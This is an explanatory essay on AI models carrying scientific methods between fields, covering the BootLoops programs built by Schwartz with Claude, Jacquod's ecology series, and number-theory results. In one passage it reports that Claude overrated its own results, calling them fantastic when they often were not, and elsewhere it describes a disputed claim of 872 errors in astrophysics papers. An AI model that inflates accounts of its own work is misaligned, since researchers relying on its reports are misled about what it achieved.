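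## Scientific methods that models have carried from one field to another

After a model suggests a link between two fields, somebody still has to adapt the borrowed method and test it. The broadest attempt so far to do all three steps is BootLoops, a collection of programs that Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, built with Anthropic's Claude in the summer of 2026.

Schwartz (2026) argues in *BootLoops* that scientists often estimate a quantity they could calculate exactly, because the exact method belongs to a distant field and few people know both fields. A language model has been trained on text from both, and it can write the code that applies the method to the problem.

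| Problem | Usual practice | What BootLoops does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing possible family trees of species | Estimate from random samples | Calculate exactly, with methods from particle physics |
| Finding how often a clinical trial design gives a wrong answer | Simulate a few thousand trials | Add up every possible outcome |
| Setting the boundaries between Medicare's star ratings | Run a grouping program that may miss the best answer | Search every possible boundary, with a method from 1958 |
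| Judging whether a place meets the US ozone limit | Use ordinary computer arithmetic | Repeat each step in exact arithmetic |

Schwartz stresses that none of the project's ingredients is new. He compares the project to filling in the space between the outer points of human knowledge rather than pushing those points further out.

### The model plans and the programs calculate

A person sets the target and the standard of proof. Claude plans the calculation, runs the programs and reads their output. If no program does what a step requires, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the collection. It wrote about a hundred new programs for the particle physics alone. The programs compute every number, so Claude doesn't have to rely on memory or mental arithmetic.

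The collection of programs grows from one problem to the next, and a later model can use it. This partly addresses Gwern's complaint that a released model can't learn from its own work.

Claude wrote most of the programs and decides which to run, so Schwartz overstates a little when he writes that no result depends on the model's judgement. He acknowledges the main danger, which is that a program with a bug might skip some of the cases and still report that it had checked them all. His remedy is to hide a known answer among the cases and see whether the program finds it.

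The physics results were checked especially well. The team derived formulas for 30 integrals that physicists need for predicting particle collisions. They then computed each integral separately with a slower numerical method, at points not used in the derivation, and accepted a formula only if the two results agreed to at least 30 digits. Fifteen of the integrals already had published formulas, and the team's formulas matched all of them. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other 15.

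This check is far more reliable than the model critics in the previous section, because two unrelated numbers almost never agree to 30 digits. However, it doesn't show whether the formula is worth having, and most fields have no comparable check.

### One method for particle collisions and coin tosses

The central transfer in BootLoops takes a method for Feynman integrals to a problem in statistics. Physicists use Feynman diagrams to picture the ways in which particles can interact, and each diagram stands for an integral. In a version named after the physicists Roman Lee and Andrei Pomeransky, the integral has this form, apart from a factor in front:

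∫ x1^(a1−1) × … × xN^(aN−1) × G(x)^(−d/2) dx1 … dxN

Each internal line of the diagram has a variable x and a whole number a. The polynomial G depends on the diagram's shape and the particles' masses and momenta, and d is the number of dimensions of space and time.

Statisticians compute a similar integral when they compare hypotheses. The evidence for a hypothesis is the probability it gives the data. If the hypothesis does not specify some quantity, they average this probability over all the quantity's possible values by integrating.

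Suppose that a coin lands heads 7 times and tails 3 times, in a particular order. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown bias x, and every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the evidence is

∫ x^7 (1−x)^3 dx = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1320

The sequence is therefore about 1.3 times as probable under the fair coin. With 8 heads and 2 tails, Schwartz's own example, the evidence for a biased coin rises to 1/495. That is about twice the figure for a fair coin, which is still weak support for bias.

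The same form covers any data that consist of counts, as long as each outcome's probability is a polynomial in the unknown quantities:

evidence = ∫ P1(x)^u1 × P2(x)^u2 × … dx

P1 is the probability of the first outcome and u1 is the number of times it occurred. Both this and the Feynman integral multiply polynomials raised to powers and then integrate, so the parts correspond:

| Feynman integral | Evidence integral |
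|---|---|
| Variable for each line of the diagram | Unknown quantity, such as the coin's bias |
| Polynomial that depends on the diagram | Polynomials that give the probability of each outcome |
| Whole-number powers of the lines | Number of times each outcome occurred |
| Relations between integrals whose powers differ by 1 | Relations between data sets that differ by one observation |
| Masses and momenta | – |

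By Gentner's standards this is a very good analogy, because almost nothing about a coin resembles a colliding particle, but the relations in the two problems match exactly. It is also stronger than most analogies because they are the same kind of mathematical object, so whatever physicists have proved about the general form also holds for the coin.

The relations in the fourth row come from integration by parts, which trades one power for another. Applied to the coin, it removes the three tails one at a time:

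∫ x^7 (1−x)^3 dx = 3/8 × ∫ x^8 (1−x)^2 dx

= 3/8 × 2/9 × ∫ x^9 (1−x) dx

= 3/8 × 2/9 × 1/10 × ∫ x^10 dx

= 3/8 × 2/9 × 1/10 × 1/11 = 1/1320

Physicists do this on a far larger scale. A single diagram can lead to thousands or even millions of integrals, which their programs reduce to a small set, the master integrals, that they evaluate only once. Schwartz's team ran those reduction routines unchanged on evidence integrals.

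The coin problem can be solved without particle physics. For harder problems, statisticians usually use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the integral from random samples. For the coin, they would draw many random values of x and average x^7 (1−x)^3. Ten thousand draws typically give an estimate within about 1% of 1/1320, and each further digit requires a hundred times as many draws. When the data contain thousands of observations, nearly all random draws land where the integrand is practically zero. Statisticians then use more sophisticated sampling schemes, but the error bars on these are themselves estimates.

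### Family trees of four species

Schwartz's main worked example is phylogenetics, the study of how species descend from common ancestors. Biologists line up the same stretch of DNA from several species and ask which branching order best explains the differences. Four species have three possible orders, ignoring the position of the common ancestor. Each order has five branches of unknown length.

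In the simplest model of mutation, all changes between DNA letters are equally likely. Along a branch of length t, a letter ends up the same with probability (1 + 3x)/4, and as any particular other letter with probability (1 − x)/4, where x = e^(−4t/3). With only two species, there would be a single branch, and the evidence would contain (1 + 3x)/4 raised to the number of matching positions and (1 − x)/4 raised to the number of mismatches. This is the same form as in the coin example, with different polynomials.

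For four species, the probability of each pattern of letters is a longer polynomial in five variables. Multiplying out the product gives an enormous number of terms, but each one is easy to integrate. For example, x1^2 × x2^3 integrates to 1/3 × 1/4. The total is an exact fraction, which the program works out from remainders after division by many prime numbers. The program then repeats the calculation with different primes and compares the result with a numerical estimate.

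When the data support two trees exactly equally, an exact calculation shows this by returning the same fraction for both. A sampling program returns two slightly different numbers, and no amount of extra sampling could prove that the support is equal.

However, the exact method works only for four or five species under simple models of mutation, while biologists often want trees of dozens or hundreds. For more realistic models, the programs give a range that is certain to contain the answer, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of species. Schwartz notes that researchers in algebraic statistics had already written such models as polynomials and computed the integrals exactly for small cases. BootLoops provided faster methods for these calculations.

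### Where rounding decides the answer

A second transfer, from numerical analysis, concerns rounding errors. Computers normally keep about 16 digits of each number and discard the rest, which is usually harmless. Schwartz illustrates the exceptions with a sequence that starts from 2 and −4 and continues by the rule

next = 111 − 1130/last + 3000/(last × the one before)

The hundredth term is very close to 6. An ordinary program gives 100 because the first tiny rounding error grows about seventeenfold at every step, and the output contains no warning.

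In ball arithmetic, a program stores each number as a midpoint and a radius, and widens the radius at every step so that the range always contains the true value. At 16 digits of precision, the program again gets a midpoint of 100 for the hundredth term, but the radius is infinite, so the user knows not to trust the result. When asked for 16 correct digits, Schwartz's version raised its precision to 240 digits and returned the right answer.

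US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion. Regulators judge a site by a figure calculated from three years of readings, and they cut off its final digits instead of rounding. A site at 70.9 therefore passes, although it would fail if the figure were rounded to 71. Earlier steps of the calculation also drop digits, so near the limit the result can depend on when and how they are dropped. Exact arithmetic is more useful here than in most cases because the last digit can determine whether a site meets the legal limit.

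### Correct links that specialists shrugged at

*The Grind Makes the Scientist*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that by the autumn Schwartz counted 36 manuscripts in 18 fields from three months' work. All were still being explored and checked, so the number measures activity more than results.

In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) writes that the links Claude found were often correct but unremarkable at first, and that he had to work with specialists to steer the programs towards questions their fields cared about. Anthropic paid for BootLoops, and Schwartz has been a visiting researcher there, so he had no obvious reason to play down Claude's contribution.

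The clearest example comes from ecology, in the study of a forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory assumes that all tree species are identical and that chance alone decides which ones spread. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation that could test the theory against counts of real trees, but it required too much computation for large forests. Claude found that the programs could handle it. The result indicated that the mix of species on the island changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

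Schwartz took this to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist who specialises in neutral theory. As Zinner retells Schwartz's account, O'Dwyer admired the calculation but expected many ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already knew, less precisely, that real forests change too fast for chance alone to explain. He suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what remained, which would show the effects of competition and of differences between species. The two then built a model on that idea.

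O'Dwyer's assessment is the only detailed public one from a field that received a method, and it comes second-hand from the person whose work he was judging. Other specialists have shown interest indirectly by becoming coauthors. Paul Lewis, who helped develop one of the standard sampling methods for evolutionary trees, is a coauthor of the papers that replace sampling with exact fractions. The population geneticist Michael Desai and the computational biologist Martin Hemberg have also coauthored papers in their areas. But Schwartz is the only author of the manuscripts on clinical trials, Medicare ratings, ozone and the authorship of disputed texts.

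The project's way of searching may explain the muted response. Schwartz had the tools first and asked Claude where else they would work. De Mestral also started from the base of his analogy, but he already wanted a better fastener. A search that starts from a method finds problems that fit it, which may not be the problems holding a field back. Ecologists already had enough numerical precision but lacked an account of what chance leaves unexplained. Zinner reports that Claude also favoured old, much-cited debates, as one would expect from a model that recalls common topics best.

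Claude was also a poor judge of its own results. It would call a result fantastic, and in particle physics Schwartz could see that it often wasn't. In other fields he couldn't tell without help. Finding a link between fields and judging its importance both require knowledge of the target field, but judging importance also depends on what researchers there currently find dull or urgent, which they seldom write down.

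### A physicist, three chatbots and an ecosystem

A smaller case from November 2026 did not involve the programs. *Fixed-Point Abundances and the Onset of Extinctions in Multispecies Lotka-Volterra Ecosystems* (Jacquod, 2026) studies how common each species is once a large ecosystem has settled down. Philippe Jacquod, a physicist in Geneva, describes the interactions between species with random numbers because nobody can measure them all. He wanted to find the average abundance and the variance, which measures how widely abundances spread around that average.

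He had already found the first few terms of a series for each. Wanting a further term, he gave his earlier paper to the free versions of several chatbots, three of which could follow the mathematics. Gemini worked out that the terms of the series for the average count the ways of joining points in pairs without any lines crossing. Jacquod knew this, but had left it out of the paper. He did not know that mathematicians who study counting problems call the results Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on) and have a formula for their sum. If species don't affect one another on average, the series is

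average = κ × (1 + y + 2y² + 5y³ + 14y⁴ + …) = κ × (1 − √(1 − 4y)) / 2y

κ is the average abundance that species would reach alone, and y combines how much the interactions vary with whether two species tend to affect each other in the same way. For y = 0.1, the five terms shown add up to 1.1264 and the formula gives 1.1270. A relative of the Catalan numbers, the Narayana numbers, gave him a formula for the general case as well. The link therefore turned an endless series into one line.

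Claude suggested replacing the series with the cavity method, which physicists invented for disordered magnets. The method removes one species, calculates how the others shift, and then requires the removed species to behave on average like the rest. This gave short formulas for both quantities. In simulations with 607 species, the formulas stayed accurate under stronger interactions than the series did.

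Ecologists already used this method, however. Jacquod cites work that brought it into theoretical ecology as early as 1989, and several recent papers that apply it to models like his. It was still useful for Claude to tell him about the method, since he was unfamiliar with it and went on to adapt it, but this is closer to a good literature search than to a discovery.

The chatbots were much weaker at the calculations. Jacquod had to correct prefactors, minus signs and other errors with pen and paper, many of them easy to spot. When shown different expressions for the variance series, Gemini failed to identify the correct one. He did almost all of the calculations himself. He used free models and let them do the algebra in text. Claude in BootLoops sent every calculation to a program, which probably accounts for much of the difference, though the models differed too.

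Jacquod also lost the transcript of his first conversation with Claude, and when he tried to recreate it, he had to ask for the cavity method by name. So the evidence that Claude made the link unprompted is his memory of the conversation, and someone else asking the same question might not have got the same answer.

### Tools from other branches of mathematics

Mathematicians face less of the ecologists' problem, because people already want the answer to a famous open question. One of BootLoops's results concerns such a question. In 1939 G. N. Watson evaluated an integral that describes how often a random walker on a cubic grid returns to its starting point when it moves equally fast in all three directions. Whether a similar formula exists for three different speeds remained open.

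Claude had written a program called Annihilator that finds the simplest differential equation a Feynman integral satisfies. Schwartz's team ran it on Watson's integral. The known formulas are products of two functions called elliptic integrals. Each function satisfies an equation of order 2, so their product satisfies one of order 4. The program showed that the general integral needs an equation of order 5 and that this equation can't be broken into simpler ones, so no formula of the hoped-for kind can exist. Anyone can confirm the key identity by differentiating, without trusting Claude. The full paper, which Schwartz is writing with the mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm, was still in preparation in October.

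A better-known case from 2026 is OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid, most points have 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², so shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives many more unit pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit.

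The tools came from algebraic number theory. Counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares is a question about the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi. The model replaced them with far larger number systems, whose existence rests on theorems that few people who study arrangements of points have reason to learn. Erdős's grid already depended on number theory, but the model took the connection much further than anyone had in eighty years. The proof establishes that the connection holds with a certainty that forest census data cannot provide.

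### The attempts that nobody publishes

All of these cases came to light because something worked, and researchers who get only plausible nonsense from a chatbot rarely write a paper about it. A success rate also can't be calculated without knowing how many links the models suggested, since thirty-six manuscripts would be an impressive yield from 40 suggestions but a poor one from 4,000. Jacquod is unusual in publishing his chats and describing which parts of them failed.

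One failure became public because it was announced as a success. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared post which reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post described an audit rather than a borrowed method, but the model's users were likewise relying on its judgement in a field they did not work in. Screening about 50,000 papers for superficial signs, such as leftover chatbot text, turned up very little. The 872 "errors" came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

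Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a study comparing simulated galaxies with observed ones. Torrey thought the study's statement that the two match was perhaps generous, but backed by evidence and not an error. Claude's proposed correction relied heavily on a single way of calibrating the observations, which astrophysicists avoid because they know individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey checked too few claims to show how many of the 872 are wrong.

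It is also unclear whether the models in these successful cases found the links or remembered them. The literature on exact evidence integrals was available to Claude before BootLoops, as were decades of papers on the cavity method in ecology. The difference hardly matters to a researcher who needs a method, but it is the main question for anyone who wants to know whether models can make new connections. Nobody can answer it from published cases without searching the training text for the link.
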